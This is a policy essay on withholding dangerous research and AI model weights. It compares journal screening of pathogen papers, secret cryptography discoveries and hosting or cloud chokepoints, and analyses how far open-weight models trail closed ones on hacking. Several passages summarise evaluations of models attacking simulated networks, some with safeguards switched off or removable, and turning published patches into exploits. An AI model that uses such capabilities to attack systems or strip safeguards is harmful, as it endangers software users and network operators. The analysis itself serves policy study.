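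That October, *Science* was about to publish a paper by Terrence Tumpey and colleagues on their reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and *Nature* a related paper on its genes. The health secretary asked the newly created NSABB to review them at the last minute. The board unanimously supported publication, and Tumpey's team added a passage on the safety of their laboratory and the work's value for public health. Kennedy wrote afterwards that he would have published even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified the paper. Six years later, *Science* and *Nature* were more cautious with the H5N1 papers and waited for the board to finish its review.

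### How often journals refused a paper

The American Society for Microbiology started screening papers for security risks before most publishers did. Its journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. Staff picked out roughly 300 for a security check because they dealt with pathogens and toxins on a government list, and sent two of those to the society's full publications board.

*One Study, Two Paths* cites a later survey of 400 journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7 per cent of those had a written policy on dual-use research, and nine (5.8 per cent) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. These figures are a rough guide, because more than half of the journals did not reply and most had no reason to expect such a paper.

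Nearly all the best-known cases ended in publication. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, list papers on the 1918 virus, H5N1, another bird flu called H7N1, and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Reviewers and editors approved all of them. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who had both served on the NSABB, say that editors have "almost always" chosen to publish in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions. The main exception they discuss is the 2013 botulinum paper.

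These records omit dangerous results that were never submitted, papers that editors with security worries rejected for another stated reason, and dangerous papers whose danger nobody recognised. Even so, journals have clearly not been a major obstacle to publication.

Rappert (2014) offers one explanation in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Reviewers expect critics to prove that a paper is risky but generally assume that research is beneficial. Editors can seldom prove that a paper would help an attacker, and they have no access to intelligence about who might want to use it. Imperiale and Casadevall want a national board to advise journals on such decisions, since editors often have to make them alone.

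### Preprints and file servers

Journals could restrain authors only while authors needed journals to reach readers. Cryptographers were the first to stop needing them, because in the 1980s they could already put files on university computers for anyone on the internet to copy. When Xerox withheld Ralph Merkle's paper in 1989, John Gilmore published it by posting it to an online discussion group.

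Biologists followed with preprints, papers that authors post online before any journal has reviewed them. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, warn that preprints may end journals' role as gatekeepers. They cite an analysis which found that 68 per cent of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them. An author whose paper might fail screening can post it on a server that doesn't screen, and loses little by doing so because scientists gain prestige from a journal's name but hardly any from a server's.

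They also compared the published rules of three large preprint servers. medRxiv, which covers medicine, had turned away work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but began accepting studies of the COVID-19 virus because doctors needed them quickly. bioRxiv, which covers biology, screened for dangerous content but seemed fairly permissive. arXiv, used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, also accepts some biology, but its rules did not mention security. At least one paper that bioRxiv refused over public health concerns later appeared on arXiv.

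Smith and Sandbrink suggest that the important preprint servers are few enough to coordinate. If one flagged a paper, the others could agree not to post it until experts had reviewed it. Authors could still post the paper on their own websites, but they couldn't avoid the review by submitting to another of these servers.

### Websites that host model weights

Hugging Face has a stronger position in AI than any journal has in biology. Özcan and colleagues call it the central repository for open models and counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in 2025. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face's downloads in the year to August 2026, according to Just Security, and users had made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

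Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, and the company does not first test what the model can do. It scans files for malicious software and removes material that breaks its rules, usually after someone complains. Developers can also require users to accept terms or request approval before downloading a model, as Meta has done with its Llama models.

Testing every upload for dangerous abilities would be expensive, and the largest models need costly hardware just to run. The site could more easily require a safety report for the few models above a certain size or score. It could also block exact copies of banned files by calculating a short code from each upload's contents and checking it against a list. Changing a single number in a file changes its code, so this method would miss modified versions.

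Hugging Face has occasionally removed a model because of what it could do. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, uploaded a model he had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, and it wrote racist abuse as readily as the board's users did. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, after people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

Users often respond to a removal by moving to another site. Civitai, a site for image-generating models, came under pressure from payment companies and in May 2025 banned models made to imitate real people. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported. The payment companies acted as gatekeepers to Civitai itself. It could not easily operate without card payments, and the companies did not need a court order to put pressure on it.

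Several laws already apply to hosts. In the United States, a website must remove a file after a valid copyright complaint or risk liability, although it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Another US law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users upload. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to process those reports. None of these laws makes a model illegal because it is dangerous, so a government would have to ban it separately.

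The US president may not be able to do that alone. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the main emergency-powers law, which presidents use for sanctions, exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of President Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Stout thinks a ban on a free model file would face the same objection, and that restrictions on services and business deals would have a better chance in court.

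If Hugging Face had to remove a model, an ordinary firm would lose the source its engineers use every day, and its lawyers would probably forbid them to look for another. A determined user could go to ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent site in China, which American law can't easily reach. Developers can also release a model without a host. In September 2023 Mistral released its first model by posting a link on Twitter that let people copy the files from each other's computers.

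### Cloud companies

Few organisations own enough hardware to run the largest open models, so most rely on cloud companies. A cloud company can run a model itself and charge for its answers, as Microsoft and Amazon began to do with DeepSeek's R1 within days of its release in January 2025. It can also rent out machines and let customers run whatever they like.

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can control their use of it much as the provider of a closed model can. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not which model they are running. Many customers choose to rent machines because their data is confidential.

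In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The rule never took effect, and it would have done little to limit the use of open weights, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

Moonshot's plans for Kimi K3 would give Washington more influence. In August 2026 the company was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their platforms, and wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Sanctions could stop American companies from paying Moonshot, but downloading the free weights involves no payment. The Commerce Department may also have claimed a broader power over cloud services with its June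 order against Anthropic. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that if the department can treat remote access to a model as an export, it could extend its rules to a wide range of activity they have never covered.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints" after developers publish weights. Computing power is a strong candidate for such a chokepoint because chips are physical, expensive and hard to copy. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia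 Chips*.

This is unusually direct evidence that a rule on computing providers can change what a developer of open models does. But the rule affects Moonshot's future models and the customers it serves directly, not the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, which other people can run on their own chips.

Cloud companies could therefore restrain a criminal group that wanted to run a very large model but could not afford the hardware, though the group might still use a stolen account or a provider in another country. A ban would not affect a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre, or someone using a model small enough for a laptop. An ordinary company would have to switch to a permitted model, which might be more expensive.

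### App stores and business customers

Apple and Google review every app in their stores and can remove one from a whole country. Regulators have used this power against DeepSeek. In early 2025, its app disappeared from Italian app stores as the privacy regulator began an investigation, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. Both governments were worried about personal data going to China. The weights stayed online, but anyone who ran them on their own computer was not sending data to DeepSeek.

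After the courts blocked Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, Congress passed a law in 2024 under which app stores and hosting companies could be fined up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing the app in the United States, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app. They restored it within a month, after Trump promised not to enforce the law. Congress could pass a similar law for model weights. Because that law would not rely on the president's emergency powers, the exemption for informational materials that limits those powers would not apply. Courts would still have to decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

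A ban of this kind works best on products that need regular updates from their maker. In 2024 the Commerce Department forbade the Russian company Kaspersky to sell its antivirus software to Americans or to update the copies they already had. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded AI model keeps working as before.

Business customers are the last gatekeepers before the public. A bank can ask where a supplier's model came from, test it and refuse to buy. Governments can influence these decisions through rules for contractors and regulated industries, or through the disclosure requirement that American officials were discussing in November. Large companies would comply quickly because they have contracts and reputations to lose, but these measures would not restrain hackers.

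### The case for banning models that fail a review

MacCarthy relies on these carriers to enforce his proposed ban on models that fail a compulsory safety review. He quotes the usual objection from Tony Peng, an AI reporter, that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". Peng thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway.

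MacCarthy compares the objection that some people would evade a ban on dangerous models to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary people and companies rarely go. Most users get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, and American law applies to all of these companies.

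Peng exaggerates how fast the largest models can be downloaded. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection, and most homes have slower connections. But no regulator has acted within hours of a release, and one surviving copy is enough to supply everyone else.

The comparison with illegal images is also weaker than it looks. Nearly every country bans these images, possessing them is a crime, and the major websites share lists of known files. No international ban covers model weights, and China's largest developers publish theirs openly. Copyright is a closer comparison, and it supports Peng as much as MacCarthy. Copyright enforcement has pushed most people towards paid services, but anyone willing to break the law can still find popular films without much difficulty.

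The two men are mostly talking about different users. A ban would greatly reduce the number of people who used a dangerous model, including careless employees and unskilled criminals who take whatever is easiest to find. That would help a lot against many small crimes, such as fraud, but much less against a few capable people trying to cause a catastrophe, because they are the most likely to find a copy.

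A ban would also take the model away from defenders. Stout argues that only cheap local models can protect billions of devices from attack, and that companies selling access to closed models should improve their security before asking for limits on open ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) takes Anthropic's concerns about hacking seriously, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that making developers check every user's identity would destroy open access. It prefers assessing each model separately and restricting the riskiest ones to vetted researchers, which is closer to MacCarthy's position than its title suggests.

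Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, would place each rule on whoever controls the relevant decision. In *Responsibility follows control*, he supports blocking a release only when rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Hosts and cloud companies would then have limited duties most of the time, and bans would be rare.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts and developers. He wants the US government to work with China's, as it already does against child abuse networks and online scams, and to make safety reviews a condition of selling in the United States. Uren gives some reason for hope, because he doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate increasingly powerful models with removable safeguards. Webster is more cautious, because Chinese officials have yet to settle their policy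 on open models.

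## How long withholding works, and who gains from the delay

Secrecy orders, licences and bans can stop the holder of a result from sharing it, but they cannot stop someone else from producing it independently. The delay lasts from the decision to withhold the result until someone else produces it. In cryptography, that has taken from about two to sixteen years. Open-weight AI models now match the hacking ability of closed ones after roughly four to seven months. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can prepare, and on whether they need the withheld model or method to do so.

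### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Public-key cryptography had been a British secret for years when Diffie and Hellman described it in 1976. James Ellis, who worked for the codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that it was possible, but he had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ made little use of these discoveries and revealed them only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

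Researchers outside GCHQ reached Ellis's idea almost seven years after he did, Cocks's system about three and a half years after him, and Williamson's about two years after him. Publication helped them go faster, because people who learn that something is possible may soon work out how to do it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman began looking for a practical system after reading Diffie and Hellman's paper, which did not contain one, and succeeded within months. GCHQ, where few people knew of Ellis's idea, had needed almost four years for the same step.

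Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. A codebreaker who uses it encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. IBM's researchers knew of the method by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's cipher for unclassified data. The NSA also knew of it and asked IBM to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that the company had strengthened the cipher against it.

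During those sixteen years, most other designers did not know to guard against differential cryptanalysis. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which proved very weak against it. Khafre, the cipher that Xerox had tried to withhold at the NSA's request, also proved very weak. The secrecy kept IBM from explaining some of DES's design choices, so critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

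These cases are a small and biased sample. Historians can measure a delay only if outsiders repeat the discovery and insiders later admit they had it first, so the sample omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered. The figures may also overstate the delay for the adversaries who mattered most. If Soviet codebreakers found differential cryptanalysis in 1975 and told nobody, secrecy gave the NSA a lead of one year over them rather than sixteen.

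### GPT-2's staged release

AI developers first tried a deliberate delay with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released the smallest version immediately and larger ones in May, August and November. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release decisions, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights.

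OpenAI called withholding the full model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version that August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). OpenAI's head start lasted about six months. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

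GPT-2 is a poor guide to the dangers of current models, since Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many weights. But withholding GPT-2 worked for about as long as withholding a leading model does now, even though training one has become far more expensive.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, published an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates.

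The comparison used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst to those that usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The testers also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. Breaking into the main network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, and that gap is the upper end of the range. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it had fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no active defenders.

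The estimate of four to seven months is for the best open model, and others were further behind. On the main network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. But at list prices, a long attack on a network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed, but Commey points out that AISI has not published the 2025 results for individual models. The narrowing may not have continued. Barry's more recent estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from hacking tests. The two organisations use different tests, so the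 figures are only roughly comparable. In general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated Kimi K3 with AISI in July and found that it was also significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found more mixed results. K3 solved some long tasks from a set that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were clearly more reliable over long attacks.

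Nobody can measure a lag until an open model catches up, so these figures describe older closed models. The newest ones have improved quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Open models may match this in under seven months or take longer.

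The gap between release dates also differs from the delay a developer would gain by withholding a model altogether. The Decoder connects K3's test results with the accusation that Moonshot trained its models on the answers of American ones. If that is true, access to the closed models helped Moonshot catch up, and a developer that let nobody use its model might stay ahead for longer. But it would lose that lead immediately to a rival that stole the weights.

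### How much exposure a delay removes

Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders need *D* months to repair them. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, attackers have *D* months to exploit the flaws. If it withholds them and rivals need *L* months to catch up, defenders can use that time to prepare. The period of exposure falls from *D* to

max(0, *D* − *L*),

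meaning *D* minus *L*, or zero if *L* is larger. The table gives the months of exposure for three values of *L* within AISI's range.

| Months defenders need (*D*) | *L* = 4 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 36 | 32 | 31 | 29 |

If withholding delays attackers by five months (*L* = 5), defenders who need three months finish in time, while those who need twelve are exposed for seven. Withholding shortens exposure by at most *L* months, so it is enough for repairs that take weeks but makes little difference to ones that take years.

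This calculation assumes that defenders can start while the model is secret. They can if someone tells them which flaws to fix, but some need the model itself to search their own software. If they first get such a model when a rival publishes one, they start at the same time as the attackers and are exposed for the full *D* months, so the developer has postponed the danger without reducing it. Vetted access avoids this for defenders the developer selects, but other defenders still have to wait.

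Defenders may also need longer when many flaws become known at once, because the same people have to fix them all. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes the wave of serious flaws that people in the industry called "Black October". He cites a report that security responders were strained, though he takes the strain as a sign that the system was working.

Programmers often publish a fix before most users have installed it, and attackers can study the change to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open model could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. Attackers may therefore learn about a flaw from its fix, however well a developer guards the model that found it.

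### Commey's model of unequal delays

The formula has one *L* for everyone, but a foreign intelligence agency can get a capable model much sooner than a petty criminal or a small hospital can. Commey's study gives different groups different delays. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities or build their own. Defenders, many of them volunteers or small organisations, have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available.

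Commey assumes that a developer already has a dangerous but useful model, and that adversaries and defenders who lack a substitute each have a constant chance of finding an adequate one in any given period. If a group's rate is λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it has a substitute by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The main example uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

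At these rates, after a year of withholding, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both chances to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. The study's main result is that, if the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it helps whichever group is slower to find a substitute more, and withholding it gives the faster group an advantage.

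The result does not show that developers should publish. Opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. The comparison also reverses if defenders are faster than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 82 points to the adversaries' chance within a year and only 22 to the defenders'. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding this one has no effect on that state. Withholding then makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh what defenders lose.

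Commey also studies a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and the public gets it *τ* years later. If defenders finish their protections at a rate of *μ* per year, and λ is the adversaries' rate, the probability that they finish before both the adversaries' substitute and the public release is

*μ*/(*μ* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*)).

With the example's rates of 2.5 for *μ* and 0.95 for *λ*, a one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, the same head start works 11 per cent of the time, and extending it indefinitely hardly helps. The length of a head start is therefore a poor guide to its value unless defenders can use the time.

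Commey compared policies by combining the benefits and harms of each into a score, where less negative is better. Commey then repeated the calculation with 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
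| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions instead of estimating them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7 per cent with narrower ones. It was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. Open weights with safeguards did well partly because Commey assumes safeguards deter many casual attackers, even though experts can remove them.

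Two assumptions deserve particular caution. The main example assumes that open weights bring at least four times the everyday benefits of controlled access, such as privacy and competition, and Commey considers the ranking of these benefits the most consequential assumption about how the model works. The study also assumes that each group finds a substitute independently of the others. In practice one release can supply them all, as when Moonshot published K3's weights and everyone could download them on the same day. The groups still could not all use them equally soon, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3.

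The study is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a ranking of policies. Nobody has good figures for how long hostile states or small defenders take to find a substitute, or for how many attackers depend on public releases. AISI's comparison of release dates does not provide them.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication would help attackers and defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have found the information anyway or cannot use it. It helps them most if they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain more if publication prompts many people to look for a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to distribute.

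A programmer can usually fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to users. Other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels, and owners could fully remove it only by giving up master keys. Publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium is worse still, because it helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

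In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help defenders less often than publishing software flaws does. They thought AI misuse would often exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which no software update can fix. This still describes fraud well, but it fits hacking less well, because programmers can fix the flaws a model finds, although the same model can then look for more.

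They also reject the argument that publishing does no harm if another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could say this and then all of them would publish. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should do. In the exposure formula, however, rivals' behaviour is fixed. That is reasonable for a single company that cannot control Moonshot or Zhipu, but a government or an international agreement might be able to lengthen *L*.

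### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break RSA. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and nobody was using it to protect real systems.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK that researchers found with Mythos Preview. The attack effectively halves the strength of the keys in bits, which is far more serious than halving the attacker's work. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing to find it, after experts had examined HAWK for two years. HAWK's designers helped to verify the result before it was published, and they withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the day after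 publication, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this was an easy case for publication. Attackers gained nothing they could use, and the designers could solve the problem for everyone by withdrawing the scheme. The designers and other cryptographers needed the full method to check the claim and look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. If the method had been withheld and NIST had adopted HAWK in the meantime, companies would have built HAWK into their products, and *D* would have grown from a day to years.

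### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic faced a less obvious choice in November, when its models produced new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind HAWK and several of the new post-quantum standards. The company showed the results privately to several cryptographers before publishing them on 30 November. A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the proposed attack would take more computation than attacks already known on two of the main standards. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) adds that the attack would need astronomically large quantum computers.

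The private review lasted a few weeks at most and kept the details confidential, but rumours still spread before it ended. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that on 26 November *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough, and that the panel's new website, which promised a statement, caused more alarm. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces some of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI laboratories were withholding important discoveries.

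### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The companies did have other unpublished discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and on 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography sooner. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

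Unlike HAWK, this cryptography is in use, so attackers could benefit from the details. A solution exists, but it spreads slowly because organisations must find and replace the old algorithms in a huge number of products. In 2024 NIST proposed retiring the older public-key algorithms by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years for their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many smaller organisations will take longer. If rivals needed five months to find the same weaknesses and a bank needed two years to replace its systems, withholding the methods would still leave the bank exposed for 19 months.

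Rivals might soon make similar discoveries. Two companies found such weaknesses within a few months of each other, although both used unusually capable models and neither revealed whether the weaknesses were the same. The announcement may also help others by letting them know there is something to find, as Diffie and Hellman's paper helped the inventors of RSA. Outsiders cannot estimate how much of the delay has already passed because the companies have kept the discovery dates secret.

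The exposure formula also doesn't account for recorded messages. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them after learning the method. If the weaknesses affect encryption and not just signatures, switching to new algorithms will protect future messages but not those already recorded. Keeping the method secret would then only delay the decryption of the recorded messages.

The case for withholding the methods is still strong. Network operators can install the new standards without knowing how an attack works, so the companies could warn them and withhold the details that would help attackers. But most cryptographers then cannot check the claim or judge how urgent it is. The Record reported in December, however, that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

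The US government may want to go further. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on cryptography research that uses AI, and argues that they would leave Americans more exposed to attack. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but not slowing the research that leads to them. The exposure formula supports this distinction. A company that finds a weakness can withhold the method while defenders prepare. If a rule stops the company from looking, defenders get no warning and do not start preparing, while researchers in other countries can keep searching.

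## Which lessons carry over to model weights

An encryption algorithm is a method, the H5N1 papers reported experiments, and a weight file is a finished product that a computer can run. How much those differences matter depends on what a government wants to prevent and how soon someone else could produce the same thing.

### An algorithm, a laboratory paper and a weight file

| | Encryption algorithm | H5N1 paper | Weight file |
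|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to use it | A programmer must turn it into software | Virologists need a high-security laboratory | Little for small models; engineers and costly hardware for the largest |
| Cost of producing it independently | A few researchers' time | A specialised laboratory and long experiments | A training run on thousands of chips |
| Producers | Mathematicians in many countries | A small number of flu laboratories | About a dozen companies, for the strongest models |
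| Partial release | Of little use, because others need the details to check it | Possible, but nobody built the channel | Possible through hosting or filtered training data |
| Recall | No | No | No, once anyone has downloaded it |
| Mainly protective | Yes | Disputed | No, it serves attack and defence alike |

What an attacker needs besides a model depends on the kind of attack. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that someone making a biological weapon would need practical expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and would have to get past suppliers who screen orders. A model can't provide most of these. Hacking requires much less, since a model that can break into a network carries out most of the attack itself.

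Few developers make the strongest models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts "roughly five frontier labs". Adding the leading Chinese developers and companies such as Meta, Amazon and Mistral brings the number to about a dozen. Encryption had far more producers by the 1990s, when researchers counted hundreds of foreign products.

Weights also differ from encryption because they can be used to attack as well as to protect. An encryption program protects its user's messages but doesn't let the user read anyone else's. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to a programmer who wants to repair them and a thief who wants to exploit them.

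### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond the harm people could already do. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, the idea entered the policy debate through a December 2023 brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton. Under this test, critics can't just show that a model gives dangerous answers, because a textbook or another model may give the same ones.

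Suppose *n* people will attempt an attack whether or not a developer releases its model. If the release raises each attacker's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and a successful attack does harm *H*, the release adds expected harm of

*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H*.

If there are 200 attackers and each one's chance of success rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the developer should expect two more successful attacks. That might be tolerable for petty fraud but not for an attack that could kill thousands. If new people also try because the model is available, their successful attacks add to the total. If defenders use the model so well that *p*₁ falls below *p*₀, the marginal risk is negative.

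Nobody can measure these probabilities directly. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed estimating marginal risk in six steps. An assessor identifies the threat, judges how serious it is without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Most of the earlier misuse studies the team examined had skipped some of these steps.

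In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines describes how it made such an estimate for its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and abilities, including on versions of both models that did not refuse harmful requests, and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. The results were similar to those of models already available to download, so the company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

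That conclusion depends on what the new model is compared with. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, each may look harmless next to the last, but together they raise it by ten points. A developer could account for this by also measuring the added risk against what people could do at a fixed earlier date. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier, where comparisons with existing open models will no longer be reassuring.

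### The 2024 advice to monitor

The US government considered marginal risk when it first decided what to do about open weights. President Biden ordered a study in October 2023, and the telecommunications agency NTIA published its report in July 2024. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three options: restrict the weights of some models, monitor them and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness.

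NTIA's *Recommendations* called for monitoring, finding too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and consider acting when a model crossed one. Possible responses ranged from protecting likely targets to letting the public use a model only through its developer's servers. Restrictions would be justified only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

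NTIA treated closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. It called the lag between them the "policymaking runway" and noted that restrictions work best before any open model has the ability in question. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI still evaluates models, but the government has not published thresholds for restricting a release. Open models also seem to be catching up with closed ones faster. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, compared with about four to seven months for hacking in 2026. NTIA's advice to monitor was reasonable at the time, but monitoring is of little use if officials take longer to agree on a response than open models take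 to catch up.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

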